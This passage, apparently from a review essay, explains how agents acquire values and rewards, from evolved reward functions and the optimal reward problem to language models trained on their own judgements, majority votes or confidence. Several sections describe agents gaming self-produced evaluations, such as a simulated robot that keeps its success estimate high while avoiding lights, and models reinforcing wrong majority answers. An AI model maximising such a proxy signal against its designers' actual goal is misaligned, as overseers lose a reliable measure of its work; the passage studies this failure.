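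He proposes that homeostatic plasticity could act as a general-purpose value system, because it responds to any disturbance of the network, not only to events that a designer has listed. It is very general, but it doesn't distinguish good disturbances from bad ones. Poison and an unusually rich meal could both push a neuron past 2 and trigger the same response. Something must ensure that the resulting changes lead the agent towards food, and in Barandiaran's simulation that was the evolution of the network's parameters under a fitness function. The plasticity explains how the agent reorganises itself during its lifetime, but not why the new organisation should be better.

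### Habits and active inference

Building a robot that continually rebuilds its own body is very hard. In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) therefore favour Di Paolo's idea that a robot might maintain habits instead of a metabolism. A habit such as drinking morning coffee depends on neural, muscular and environmental processes that themselves depend on its regular performance, so it fades if the person stops. An agent with such habits could evaluate situations by whether they allow the habits to continue.

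This would produce criteria that the designer had not written and that survival did not dictate. But it sets a low standard for what counts as a value. Smoking, one of the examples given by Kiverstein and colleagues, sustains itself while harming the smoker. The light that strengthened its own connection to the value system, described at the end of the discussion of acquired value, also perpetuated itself. A habit is more than a single runaway connection because it involves a wider network of processes that need each other, but that does not obviously make it a better guide to what is worth doing.

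Kiverstein and colleagues hope to describe such agents mathematically with the free energy principle, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It starts from the fact that an organism spends most of its time in a limited range of states. A fish, for instance, is nearly always in water. The surprise of an observation is minus the logarithm of its probability:

surprise = −ln(probability)

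If a fish senses water with probability 0.99, the surprise of sensing it is about 0.01, while an observation with probability 0.01 has a surprise of about 4.6. An organism can't calculate surprise directly, because an observation has too many possible causes, but it can calculate free energy, which is never smaller than the surprise. By acting to keep free energy low, which the theory calls active inference, the fish stays where fish can survive.

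The free energy principle applies to more than agents. Two pendulums hung from the same beam can synchronise, and a theorist can describe each as inferring the other's motion. Kiverstein and colleagues call this "mere" active inference, because a pendulum can't alter its relation to its surroundings. In *adaptive* active inference, an agent compares sequences of actions and chooses the one with the lowest expected free energy. It favours actions that should bring preferred observations or yield information. If staying put scores 2 for preference and 0 for information, while exploring scores 1 and 1.5, the agent explores because the total is higher. Researchers have used this approach to simulate a bacterium that learns to swim towards food.

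This calculation requires existing preferences. Kiverstein and colleagues trace them to the agent's needs and the history that formed its habits, which is a reasonable account of where an animal's preferences might come from. Most existing models don't let an agent develop even its options this way, because researchers specify in advance the action sequences it can choose from. Kiverstein and colleagues suggest that habits would narrow the choice for a more open-ended agent, but they concede that nobody has yet built the formal models they have in mind.

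Critics doubt that the mathematics fits living agents. Some argue that a system described by the principle forgets its history once it returns to its steady state, whereas organisms go through lasting changes, such as metamorphosis or learning a skill. Aguilera and colleagues argue that the equations apply only when an agent and its environment influence each other symmetrically. An agent that seeks out food is supposed to regulate its relationship with its environment more than the environment does. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that some systems keep approaching stable states without settling in any, and so can retain a history. It is still an open question whether active inference can model such systems.

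### Does any existing machine qualify?

Di Paolo and Iizuka don't think their own robots construct criteria that their designers did not supply. They distinguish a model of autonomy, which helps explain it, from an instance of it. When Barandiaran's simulated agent runs out of energy, the program may end the trial, but no body falls apart. If a designer fully specifies a system, including how it may later change, its goals remain the designer's. Di Paolo and Iizuka also warn against treating autonomy as a job for one component. To show how fragile that approach is, they present a model agent that issues instructions to itself.

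They think roboticists have neglected the periods between tasks, when people are open to distraction and often form new goals. In their example, someone puts down a page, hears a car horn, looks out of the window, and decides to tidy the garden. The horn led to a new goal, but the person already cared about the garden and had been meaning to work on it, so even here the standard behind the goal already existed.

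Georgeon and Riegler (2019), in *CASH only*, are more optimistic about software. They argue that a program can gain autonomy by acquiring new computational processes from experience, as patterns of interaction that it can simulate internally and then carry out. Such a program would keep developing its relation to its environment, which they think could lead to genuine agency. This is a plausible route to new behaviour and new ways of perceiving. However, it would satisfy Di Paolo and Iizuka only if the program's own activity also kept it in existence, and an ordinary program remains on disk regardless of how well it performs.

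The talk abstract *Desire homuncularism* applies a similar test to the Go-playing program AlphaGo and, more tentatively, to large language models. These systems seem to lack "skin in the game"; AlphaGo, for example, is no worse off after losing a game. The abstract proposes that this is because complex desires about the world must be built out of simpler ones. The argument rests on an intuition about what caring requires, and a critic could reply that a program may pursue a goal competently whether or not anything is at stake for it.

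Di Paolo and Iizuka nevertheless see no contradiction in designing an autonomous machine. The designer would have to provide the materials and conditions for a system to form and maintain itself, instead of specifying the finished system. They consider evolutionary robotics an important step in this direction because the designer constrains the result less directly, although someone still has to write the fitness function.

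## Can evolution or a second learning process design the reward?

A designer who has written a fitness function may not have to write a reward function as well. Someone simulating animals might know only that the animals should stay alive, and use a program to test whether rewarding them for eating, drinking or hiding helps them survive. Survival is then the outer objective, the fixed standard for judging a reward function, and the animals don't have to learn from it directly.

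In the inner process of this arrangement, an agent learns its behaviour from a reward function. The outer process scores that behaviour by the outer objective, changes the reward function to raise the score, and lets an agent learn again. The outer process can be natural selection, an exhaustive search, a gradient calculation, or a language model that writes reward functions as code.

### Ackley and Littman's inherited evaluations

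In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether learning could occur if natural selection were the only feedback. They simulated creatures in a world with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, trees to shelter in, and walls. Each creature had two small neural networks. Its action network turned what it sensed into a movement, starting from inherited weights that changed with learning. Its evaluation network rated the creature's situation with a single number, using inherited weights that stayed fixed for life. A move became more likely in similar situations if the number rose after it, and less likely if the number fell.

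Ackley and Littman did not program the creatures to value plants, which were their food. A creature that inherited a high rating for nearby plants learned to approach them, so it was more likely to live long enough to reproduce than one that inherited a low rating and learned to walk away.

*Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026) rebuilt this world on a 100 by 100 grid. The creatures can see four squares in each direction. A plant four squares away produces an input of 0.5, and one three squares away produces about 0.67. If the evaluation network gives plants a weight of 1, moving from four squares away to three raises the weighted sum by about 0.17, and the creature learns to repeat the step. If the weight is −1, the same step lowers the sum, and the creature learns to avoid it. The program uses only the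 direction of the change, not its size, and may repeat each learning update up to 20 times.

Ackley and Littman compared creatures that both learned and evolved with creatures that only learned, only evolved, kept fixed random weights, or wandered at random. They found that populations survived better with both learning and evolution than with either alone. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo point out that the original paper gave few of its settings and no statistical tests, so it is hard to know how large or reliable the differences were. The rebuild's figures come from 4,000 runs of each kind. A run ended when every creature was dead, or after 2,000 steps.

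| Population | Mean survival (steps) | Runs still going at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 479 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 347 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | 133 |
| Random wandering | 864 | 132 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 92 |

Combining evolution and learning again did best, but evolution added only about 61 steps to what learning achieved alone. Evolution without learning did worse than random wandering. These runs are probably a poor test of evolution, because 2,000 steps leave little time for selection to improve a population. Ackley and Littman reported some of their effects only after more than three million steps. The form of the controller mattered more than evolution in these runs. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of adjustable if-then rules, creatures that learned but did not evolve lasted 1,149 steps, longer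 than the neural-network creatures that did both.

### When behaviour becomes innate

Ackley and Littman also followed one well-adapted population far beyond the original time limit. At first, its members had to learn to approach plants, but later generations tended to do so from birth. This is an example of the Baldwin effect, which the psychologist James Mark Baldwin described in 1896. A creature born with a mutation that made it approach plants saved the time its rivals spent learning to do so. Selection therefore gradually made the learned behaviour innate, even though parents did not pass on what they had learned.

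Inherited evaluations can then deteriorate. A creature that flees carnivores from birth has little need to learn to flee, so mutations that make its evaluation network rate carnivores as good may do it no harm and can accumulate. Ackley and Littman concluded that the well-adapted action network had apparently shielded a badly adapted evaluation network from selection.

Inborn caution probably doesn't shield a faulty evaluation from selection perfectly. A creature that keeps learning from the faulty evaluation should slowly unlearn its caution, so the fault stays hidden from selection only if carnivores are rare or lives are short. If carnivores became more common, the fault could start to get creatures killed. Selection therefore keeps an inherited value accurate only while the creatures' survival depends on learning from it.

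### Evolved rewards for homeostatic drives

In *Valency for Adaptive Homeostatic Agents* (2005), Damoulas, Cos-Aguilera and colleagues argued that genes should leave behaviour partly unspecified and let learning complete it. Their simulated agents had one or two drives, such as energy, each with ten levels from 0.1 to 1.0. An action could raise or lower a drive by 0.1, or leave it unchanged. The agents had to raise their drives to 1.0 and keep them there.

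In one version, the genome was a table giving a reward between 0 and 10 for each change in a drive. In another, it held the weights of a small neural network that produced the reward. Both kinds of agent spent at least 10,000 cycles learning which actions to choose before the program scored them. Agents in a third version could not learn and inherited the values of the actions themselves.

With one drive and a stable world, all three versions could produce perfect agents, although the versions with learning needed fewer generations. With two drives and a test that required the best action every time, the version without learning had not produced a perfect agent after 50,000 generations. Damoulas and colleagues then reversed the effects of the actions in every generation. The learning agents coped after some early fluctuations, but the others did not. Even when the reversals came every 600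 generations, the fitness of the agents that could not learn dropped suddenly at each one.

Suppose pressing a red button raises an agent's energy and pressing a blue one lowers it. If the buttons' effects later swap, genes that make the agent press red become harmful, but genes that reward a rise in energy from 0.4 to 0.5 more than a fall from 0.4 to 0.3 remain useful, because the agent can learn which button now raises its energy.

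The experiment was well suited to this solution because the effects of actions changed between generations while the target, a full drive, stayed the same. If the target had also changed, an inherited reward function would presumably have become harmful in the same way as an inherited habit. Two of the versions also had a long period of learning that the third lacked.

An unsuitable reward can also make learning work against evolution. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) rewarded simulated agents according to their energy, and the agents lost interest in mating. Adding a reward that made mating always pleasant solved the problem. Learning could then keep a population alive where evolution alone led to extinction. But it also kept poorly adapted agents alive, which hid their defects from selection. Roughly the reverse happened to Ackley and Littman's creatures, whose good innate behaviour hid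 their bad evaluations.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave a precise definition of what the outer process is looking for. It needs an agent A that learns from rewards, a set of possible reward functions, a range of environments with a probability for each, and a fitness function F. When A spends its lifetime in an environment and learns from reward function r, the result is a history h of everything it experienced and did. The fitness function gives that history a score, F(h). The optimal reward function is then:

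r* = the r in the set that gives the highest average F(h) over the range of environments

The definition doesn't require r* to resemble F. r* also depends on the agent, since a reward function that suits a fast learner may not suit a slow one. Singh and colleagues say that Ackley and Littman evolved secondary rewards directly, whereas their own method searches for primary rewards, from which each agent learns a value function in its own environment.

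In one of their experiments, an agent lives on a 6-by-6 grid divided by barriers into four areas. Food is always available in one corner and water in another, and both corners change from one environment to the next. Eating stops the agent's hunger for one step. Drinking stops its thirst for a random number of steps, about ten on average, and a thirsty agent can't eat. Fitness increases by 1 for every step on which the agent isn't hungry, so drinking doesn't increase it directly.

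Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst. The agents learned by reinforcement learning over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. These were the rewards in the best function:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The left column looks odd because a fed agent receives more reward when it is thirsty, but that combination is rare, so the number probably has little effect. The top row, where a hungry agent loses 0.04 more per step if it is also thirsty, matters more. Every reward function that outperformed the best one that ignored thirst included some penalty of this kind.

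A rough calculation suggests why the penalty has to be small. A drink spares the agent about ten steps of thirst, each penalized by 0.04, so it is worth about 0.4. A meal for an agent that isn't thirsty raises the reward from −0.01 to 0.5, a gain of 0.51. If the penalty were 0.4 per step, a drink would be worth about 4, or nearly eight meals, and the agent would have good reason to stay beside the water. Some reward functions kept agents free of thirst for longer than the best one did, but those agents ate too rarely.

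The most obvious choice, a positive reward for being fed and 0 for everything else, performed very badly, probably because of how these agents explore. Their estimates start near 0, so a small negative reward makes the actions they have tried look worse than those they haven't, and they try the others. A reward of 0 doesn't have this effect. A different method of exploration might also help these agents, and so remove part of the advantage of paying attention to water.

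A second experiment produced something like curiosity. The agent could open boxes, but they contained no food for the first 10,000 steps of its life. The best reward function made a half-open box slightly less unpleasant than a closed one when the agent was hungry. The agent therefore practised opening boxes early and already knew how to open them when the food appeared. An agent with the best reward based only on fitness still had to learn that boxes led to food. The result supports the idea that evolution could favour play, although in this experiment the boxes reliably contained food later.

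Such a search takes a lot of computation. Running a single lifetime for each of the 3,240 reward functions takes 243 million steps, and Singh and colleagues also varied the learning settings and averaged over different environments. They searched exhaustively to show what optimal rewards look like, not to offer a practical way of finding them.

### Why a limited agent may need a different reward

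A designer who wants an agent to eat may do better by rewarding something else. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, attribute this to the agent's limits. An agent with unlimited ability to plan and learn would already find the best way to serve the designer's objective, so they conjecture that no other reward could improve its performance. A real agent has limited foresight and a simplified model of the world, and a different reward may help it compensate for these weaknesses.

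They tested this with a simulated bird that looked for worms in three dead-end corridors. Whenever it ate a worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. Finding a worm could require planning eight steps ahead. A bird that could plan that far did as well as possible when rewarded only for eating. One that planned fewer steps ahead often saw no reward and wandered.

The alternative reward included a bonus for actions that the bird had not taken recently in its present position:

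bonus = weight × (1 − 1/steps since the bird last took this action here)

With a weight of 1, repeating an action after two steps earns 0.5, and repeating it after ten earns 0.9. The bonus led the bird to search the corridors more systematically. At some intermediate planning depths, it helped as much as planning two more steps ahead. It made no difference to a bird that planned eight steps ahead, or to one that didn't plan at all and so couldn't use any reward.

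In another test, the bird could see a worm only when they were on the same square, and it planned as if its current observation contained everything it needed to know.

| Bird | Worms eaten per step | Average steps per worm |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.0000086 | about 116,000 |
| Acting at random | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Best alternative reward | 0.0745 | 13 |
| No such limits, tracks where worms might be | 0.1153 | 9 |

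The bird with the designer's own objective did far worse than one that acted at random. However, the reward bonus depended on how long ago the bird had taken each action, which its observations did not include, so part of the improvement may have come from giving the bird a kind of memory. A designer who could add memory to the planner directly might need the bonus less.

The best reward can also be almost the opposite of curiosity. In a third environment, the bird's location sensor could not distinguish two squares inside a dark room. When the bird was rewarded only for eating, it kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best reward function penalised places where the model made persistent errors, so the bird took the long way round. It then ate 0.0895 worms per step, up from 0.0138, while the best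 possible route around the room gives 0.0903.

This reward also worked in a world with no dark room, where a fan blew the bird away from the worm. With it, the bird earned 0.0782 per step, compared with 0.0806 under a reward tuned to that world and 0.0335 under the reward for eating. The transfer is encouraging, but both worlds contained a place that the bird's model described badly and a safe path around it. Because Sorg and colleagues built the foraging worlds to expose particular weaknesses, they also tried a standard problem from other researchers, in which a two-jointed arm has to swing its tip above a line. Rewarding the tip's height helped at every setting except the one with the crudest representation of the arm's position.

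### Adjusting the reward within one lifetime

Evolution and exhaustive search evaluate a reward function only after an agent's life is over, so they are little help to a single robot. Earlier solutions to the optimal reward problem did not use an agent's experience while it was running. Sorg, Singh and Lewis proposed using that experience in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*.

The agent plans a few steps ahead with its current reward function and is more likely to choose actions with higher planned values. After each action, a program can calculate how a small change to each parameter of the reward function would have changed the probability of that action. When the agent scores well on the designer's objective, the program shifts the parameters in the direction that makes the recent actions more likely, and the agent continues planning with the updated reward function.

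In 2018 Zeyu Zheng, Junhyuk Oh and Satinder Singh extended the idea to agents that learn a policy without planning. A neural network produces an intrinsic reward, which the agent adds to the reward from the task. Their algorithm repeats these steps:

1. The agent acts for a while and records both rewards.
2. It changes its policy to increase the sum of the two.
3. It measures how further changes to the new policy would affect the task reward alone.
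4. It works backwards through step 2 to find how the intrinsic reward affected the new policy, and changes the intrinsic reward to increase the task reward.

For example, suppose a number p describes how strongly the agent in the food-and-water world tends to seek water when it is thirsty. The task gives no immediate reward for drinking, but the agent receives an intrinsic reward of b = 0.2. If the learning rate is 0.1 and the simplified update is p + 0.1 × b, then p rises from 1 to 1.02. Further experience shows that the task score increases by 3 for each unit of p. Since one more unit of b would have added 0.1 to p, it would have added about 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 to the score. With an outer learning rate of 0.5, the program raises b by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, to 0.35, so the agent now gets more reward for drinking, although no person chose the increase.

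Zheng, Oh and Singh added the method to standard learning programs for Atari video games and simulated walking bodies, and it improved results on most of the tasks. Step 4 traces back through only one update of the policy, so an intrinsic reward whose benefits appear only after thousands of updates, such as one for practising on empty boxes, would get little credit.

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng and colleagues (2020) dealt with this by training the reward function over many lifetimes. Each lifetime began with a new, unskilled agent that learned from the intrinsic reward alone. The reward network kept a memory of the agent's history, so it could encourage exploration early in life and give different rewards later. In one small world, an object that had been good to collect became bad halfway through the lifetime, and a bad one became good. Because this change came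 at the same time in every training lifetime, the learned reward could discourage the agent beforehand from committing fully to the object that was good at first.

The learned rewards also helped agents that used a different learning algorithm or whose movement actions had swapped effects. A copied policy would send an agent with swapped actions the wrong way. Damoulas and colleagues found the same advantage for evolved rewards when they reversed the effects of their agents' actions. In both cases, the reward function specified which results were worth reaching, and the agent learned how to reach them.

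Bailey (2024), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, used an algorithm called RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation) to update the rewards of simulated creatures while they lived in a simple ecosystem. The population gave up a behaviour that had been rewarding at first but eventually harmed it.

### Learned update rules and rewards written by language models

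An outer process can also design the rule that turns rewards into changes in behaviour. Researchers have usually written such rules by hand, as they did with temporal-difference learning. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the handwritten rule with a neural network. The network determines how an agent updates its policy and a set of internal predictions, some of which have no meaning fixed in advance. The outer process trains the network on the experience of many agents in many environments to increase the reward they earn.

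The discovered rule outperformed all existing rules on a standard set of Atari games, and it beat several leading algorithms on difficult benchmarks that were not used to discover it. This is much stronger evidence for two-level learning than the small-grid experiments of 2009 and 2010. But the outer process only improved how the agents used reward. People had already decided what would earn it, since the agents learned to maximise scores that came with the games.

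Language models have made it easier to search for reward functions. The best-known early system is Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023. Eureka gave GPT-4 a description of a robot task and the simulator's code, and GPT-4 wrote several reward functions as programs. Eureka trained a simulated robot with each one and scored the results by a fixed measure of success. It then gave GPT-4 the best program and statistics from its training, and GPT-4 wrote a new batch. The resulting rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of the 29 tasks tested.

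A typical Eureka search used five rounds of 16 programs, or 80 reward functions. Singh and colleagues needed 3,240 for a much smaller world because their search had no information about which numbers were plausible. A language model can start with plausible terms, such as a reward for moving forward and a penalty for falling when a robot is learning to walk. An engineer can also check the resulting program by reading it, as with any handwritten rule. But reading a reward function doesn't always reveal what behavior it will produce, as the penalty of 0.04 for thirst shows.

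Later systems changed how the search works. R* (2025) keeps a population of reward programs and exchanges parts between them. A separate process tunes their numerical settings, partly using comparisons of robot behaviour by critics that a language model wrote, so the model starts to influence the standard for judging behaviour as well as the reward. In REvolve (2025), people compare examples of behaviour, and their preferences determine which reward programs survive. This helps with tasks such as driving, where people may recognise good behaviour but struggle to write a formula for it.

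### What the outer objective still decides

These methods can discover rewards that the designer didn't know would help. Singh and colleagues counted only being fed as success, and their search found that the reward should also depend on thirst, and how strongly. Recognising success is often easier than working out which rewards will produce it, so this saves the designer work.

Before the search begins, the designer still chooses what the reward can depend on, the range of environments, and the measure of fitness. In the food-and-water world, the reward functions could refer only to hunger and thirst, so the search could not have produced a reward for exploring a new corner. If water had never been necessary for eating, the search would not have selected for rewards that discourage thirst. And if fitness had counted steps without thirst instead of steps without hunger, the same program would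 have produced an agent that valued water and might never eat.

Removing the explicit objective doesn't remove all of these choices. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) simulate agents that have no explicit rewards or learning objectives and change through reproduction, mutation and selection. No formula ranks the agents, but the rules of the simulated world still affect which of them leave offspring. A third process could revise the outer objective, but it would need its own standard, which raises the regress problem again.

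A more powerful search also does more harm when the outer objective is wrong. If a designer scores reward functions by how many worms the bird eats, but wants it to leave enough worms to breed, a low-scoring reward function may do little damage because the bird finds few worms. A higher-scoring one helps the bird eat them all.

Much of this learning also happens before the agent's life begins. An agent that inherits a penalty for thirst can't revise it if its world turns out to have water everywhere. The methods of Sorg and colleagues and of Zheng, Oh and Singh can revise a reward during a lifetime, but only while something keeps supplying the score. A video game always shows the score on the screen, but a household robot may have to wait for its owner to say whether the kitchen is clean. If the robot judges the kitchen itself, its own evaluation replaces the outer objective.

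## What happens when an agent learns from evaluations it produces itself?

A household robot that scores how clean the kitchen is can learn without waiting for its owner's feedback. This works only as long as high scores correspond to a clean kitchen, and learning can break that connection by changing how the robot behaves. Rohde and Di Paolo demonstrated this problem in a simulated robot simple enough for them to explain every movement.

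### A robot that estimates its own success

The robot was a disc with two wheels and two light sensors. In each trial it had to approach four to six lights, one after another, each appearing 40 to 120 units away in a random direction. Each sensor was on when the light was within its half-circle and off otherwise, so it could not measure brightness or distance. One half-circle was centred 60° to the left of straight ahead and the other 60° to the right.

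A program evolved the robot's neural network in populations of 30. The network had an extra output neuron, which did not affect the wheels but whose activity had to track how close the robot was to the light and how quickly that was changing. Fitness was essentially the product of two scores, one for getting close to the lights and one for this neuron's accuracy. Rohde and Di Paolo included the neuron as a minimal counterpart to the brain structures that neuroscientists identify as value systems.

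One evolved robot was analysed in detail because it was simple and used the most common strategy. Its extra neuron received input only from the two sensors.

| Sensors switched on | Position of the light | Estimate of success | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Almost directly behind, or no light | About 0 | Slowly forward, drifting right |
| Right only | To the right | About 0 | Sharp turn to the right |
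| Both | Roughly ahead | About 0.5 | Almost straight, drifting right |
| Left only | To the left | About 0.8 | Turn to the left |

The estimate followed the robot's progress with remarkable accuracy, even though it seems absurd to rate a light on the left as good and a light on the right as bad. It was accurate because of how the robot moved. At the start of a trial, the robot turned right until the light entered the left sensor's field. The left sensor then stayed on for the rest of the approach, so if it was off, the robot had not yet found the light and was probably far away. During the approach, the robot drove almost straight with both sensors on. The light gradually slipped out of the right sensor's field, and the robot made a short left turn to bring it back. When the robot arrived, it circled the light anticlockwise, which kept the light on its left and the estimate at 0.8.

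The straight stretches became shorter as the robot got closer. Suppose it sets off with the light 10° to its left and turns when the light reaches 30°. By trigonometry, it travels about 68 units before turning if it starts 100 units away, but only 14 if it starts 20 units away. If it moves one unit per step and each turn takes ten steps, the average estimate over a stretch and a turn is 0.54 when it starts 100 units away and 0.63 when it starts 20 units away. Averaged over time, the output of a neuron with only three levels could therefore reflect a gradual approach.

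In one trial, the light jumped to a new position that happened to be in the left sensor's field. The robot began its approach immediately, and its estimate stayed high although the robot was still far from the light. Rohde and Di Paolo call this justified optimism, since the robot would soon arrive, and consider the estimate a better measure of performance here than distance. This is reasonable, but it means the neuron indicated the stage the robot had reached in its routine, and only indirectly its distance from the light.

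### Semantic drift

In the next experiment, Rohde and Di Paolo replaced the fitness measure with the robot's own estimate. Only the strengths of the three connections from the sensors to the motors could change, while the connections to the estimating neuron stayed fixed. Evolution stood in for learning within one brain, which Edelman's theory also describes as a process of selection.

The robot soon became worse at finding lights, even though its connections changed only slightly. After 50 generations it avoided lights. A light on the left still produced an estimate of 0.8, but that estimate no longer meant that the robot had reached its target. Rohde and Di Paolo call this semantic drift, in which a value signal stops indicating what it used to because the agent's behaviour has changed.

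Suppose the original robot spends 10% of a trial searching, with an estimate of 0, 40% approaching the light, with an estimate of 0.5, and 50% circling it, with an estimate of 0.8. Its average estimate is 0.1 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. A second robot, which steers away while keeping the light behind its left side, has an estimate of 0.8 throughout. Selection for high estimates favours the second robot, although it never reaches a light.

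A further comparison helps explain why the decline was so fast. Rohde and Di Paolo took robots that already approached lights well and evolved the estimating neuron in two versions. In one the robots' behaviour was fixed, and in the other it could keep evolving. Both light-seeking and estimation were better on average when behaviour was fixed. Rohde and Di Paolo had expected the opposite, because robots that kept evolving could adopt movements that were easier to judge. The accuracy of the estimates turned out to be very sensitive to small changes in movement.

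Rohde and Di Paolo conclude that an "embodied value system" is a contradiction in terms. If a value system is part of the whole system that produces behaviour, its signals get their meaning from that behaviour, so it can't evaluate the behaviour from outside. To guide learning reliably, it would have to be separate from that system and apply criteria fixed in advance. But then it would be rigid, as Rutkowska complained, and couldn't produce new values.

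The estimating neuron could also send signals to the rest of the network. In some robots it came to inhibit the right motor, which helped the robot turn left when the light moved out of the right sensor's field. The neuron was passing on an inverted copy of the right sensor's signal, but because its activity matched the robot's success, a neuroscientist recording from it might mistake it for a value system that guides learning. A correlation between a brain structure's activity and success is therefore weak evidence that the structure evaluates anything.

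### Is an embodied value system impossible?

The experiment is good evidence that semantic drift can happen, but not that it must. It relies on a detailed analysis of one robot. The task required no learning, as Rohde and Di Paolo acknowledge, and the robot was already good at it, so its performance had much more room to get worse than to improve. The estimating neuron had also evolved only to describe one way of moving, not to guide changes in that movement. Ackley and Littman's simulation, by contrast, selected for evaluations that were effective at guiding learning.

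The charge of contradiction also seems too strong for robots such as Darwin VII. Darwin VII's taste sensor was part of its body, and its signals changed the robot's behaviour, but a conductive cube tasted good however the robot had driven up to it. A value signal is more vulnerable to semantic drift the more its meaning depends on the behaviour being learned. A sensor that switched on only when the robot touched the lamp would have been much safer than the evolved estimate, but it would have provided no guidance during the approach. The evolved estimate could do so with crude sensors only because it relied on the robot's habits.

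### Language models that judge their own answers

Since 2024, researchers have trained language models on their own evaluations, which raises a similar problem on a much larger scale. In each round of training, the model generates several answers to a question, and a procedure scores each one. A training algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Ordinarily, the scores come from an answer key or from a reward model, a separate network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

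In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) prompted a language model to grade its own answers, then trained it on pairs of higher- and lower-graded answers. They argued that human judgement may limit a reward model trained on human preferences, and that a frozen reward model can't improve alongside the language model. After three rounds, their version of Llama 2 70B outperformed Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions. They report that the model also became better at grading. However, AlpacaEval uses a language model as its judge, so a high score could partly reflect preferences that language models share.

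Later researchers found weaknesses in the loop. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the method improves the model's answers without training it to judge better, and a judge that stops improving becomes easy to exploit. A successor called Meta-Rewarding adds a third role, in which the model grades its own judgements. This may produce a better judge, but the model has no independent standard for grading those judgements either. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that existing methods did poorly in mathematics, and proposes having the model judge individual steps of its reasoning instead of whole answers.

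Mathematics is a particularly useful test because most problems have a definite answer. Researchers can hide the answers from the model during training and use them afterwards to check its own evaluations.

### Majority vote as reward

One simple way to score answers without a key is to treat the model's most common answer as provisionally correct. If 40 of 64 attempts at a problem end in 12, each of those 40 earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this method in *TTRL* to train models on test questions without showing them the correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. Its average over four tests rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although it did slightly worse on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

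The model improved even though only 37% of the majority answers on AIME were correct at first. Zuo and colleagues explain this partly by "lucky hits", in which a wrong attempt differs from a wrong majority answer and so still gets the correct reward of 0. Because the model's mistakes were scattered, 92% of the individual rewards were correct.

This figure is weak evidence that the model was learning correct answers, because rewards can be mostly accurate and still reinforce a wrong one. Suppose the correct answer is 12, and of ten attempts, three give 15, one gives 12, and the other six all differ. The three 15s get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, so six of the ten rewards are correct. But the algorithm compares each reward with the question's average, 0.3, so it makes 15 more likely and every other answer, including 12, less likely. The model was initially right only about 13% of the time,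 so a rule that gave every attempt 0 would have been about 87% accurate and taught it nothing. Most of the useful training probably came from problems on which the majority was right.

Even so, the method can do more than copy the model's original votes. On another set of problems, a smaller model's average attempt after training was over 20 percentage points more accurate than its majority votes had been before. The votes the model learns from improve as it does. Part of the gain may come from simpler changes, such as learning to finish an answer in the expected format. In one test, accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest problems, where answers also became 73% shorter, and by 17 points on the hardest.

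### Confidence as reward

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, rewarded a model for being confident. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives every possible next token a probability. Their measure, self-certainty, is the average distance between these probabilities and a uniform distribution, in which all tokens are equally likely:

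self-certainty = average over the answer's tokens of [−average over the vocabulary of ln(vocabulary size × probability)]

With a vocabulary of two tokens, self-certainty is 0 when the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, 0.51 when they are 0.9 and 0.1, and 1.61 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. The calculation does not take into account whether the answer is correct.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems with different rewards. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each version solved.

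| Reward during training | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH500) | Writing code (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 |
| Correct answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 |
| Confidence | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 |

Both self-generated rewards produced most of the improvement in mathematics that rewarding correct answers did. Rewarding confidence also improved the model's programming, although the training problems included no programming. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the confidence reward encourages the model to spell out its reasoning in steps it can follow.

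### When the signal stops tracking correctness

These gains depend on the model's favourite answers being right often enough. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what happens when a model learns from its majority votes. The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of all other answers. If training ran to completion in each round, it would change the odds as follows:

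new odds of the majority answer = old odds × e^(1/β)

Here β is the strength of a penalty for departing from the previous version of the model. Suppose β is 1, and 40% of a model's attempts give a particular wrong answer, 35% give the correct one, and 25% give various others. The wrong answer wins the vote, and its share rises to 64%, 83% and 93% over three rounds. The correct answer's share falls from 35% to 21%, 10% and 4%. In real training, the shares change less in each round. But as long as the majority answer stays the same, the model ends up always giving that answer, right or wrong. He et al. call this sharpening, and argue that other rewards based on a model's confidence have a similar effect.

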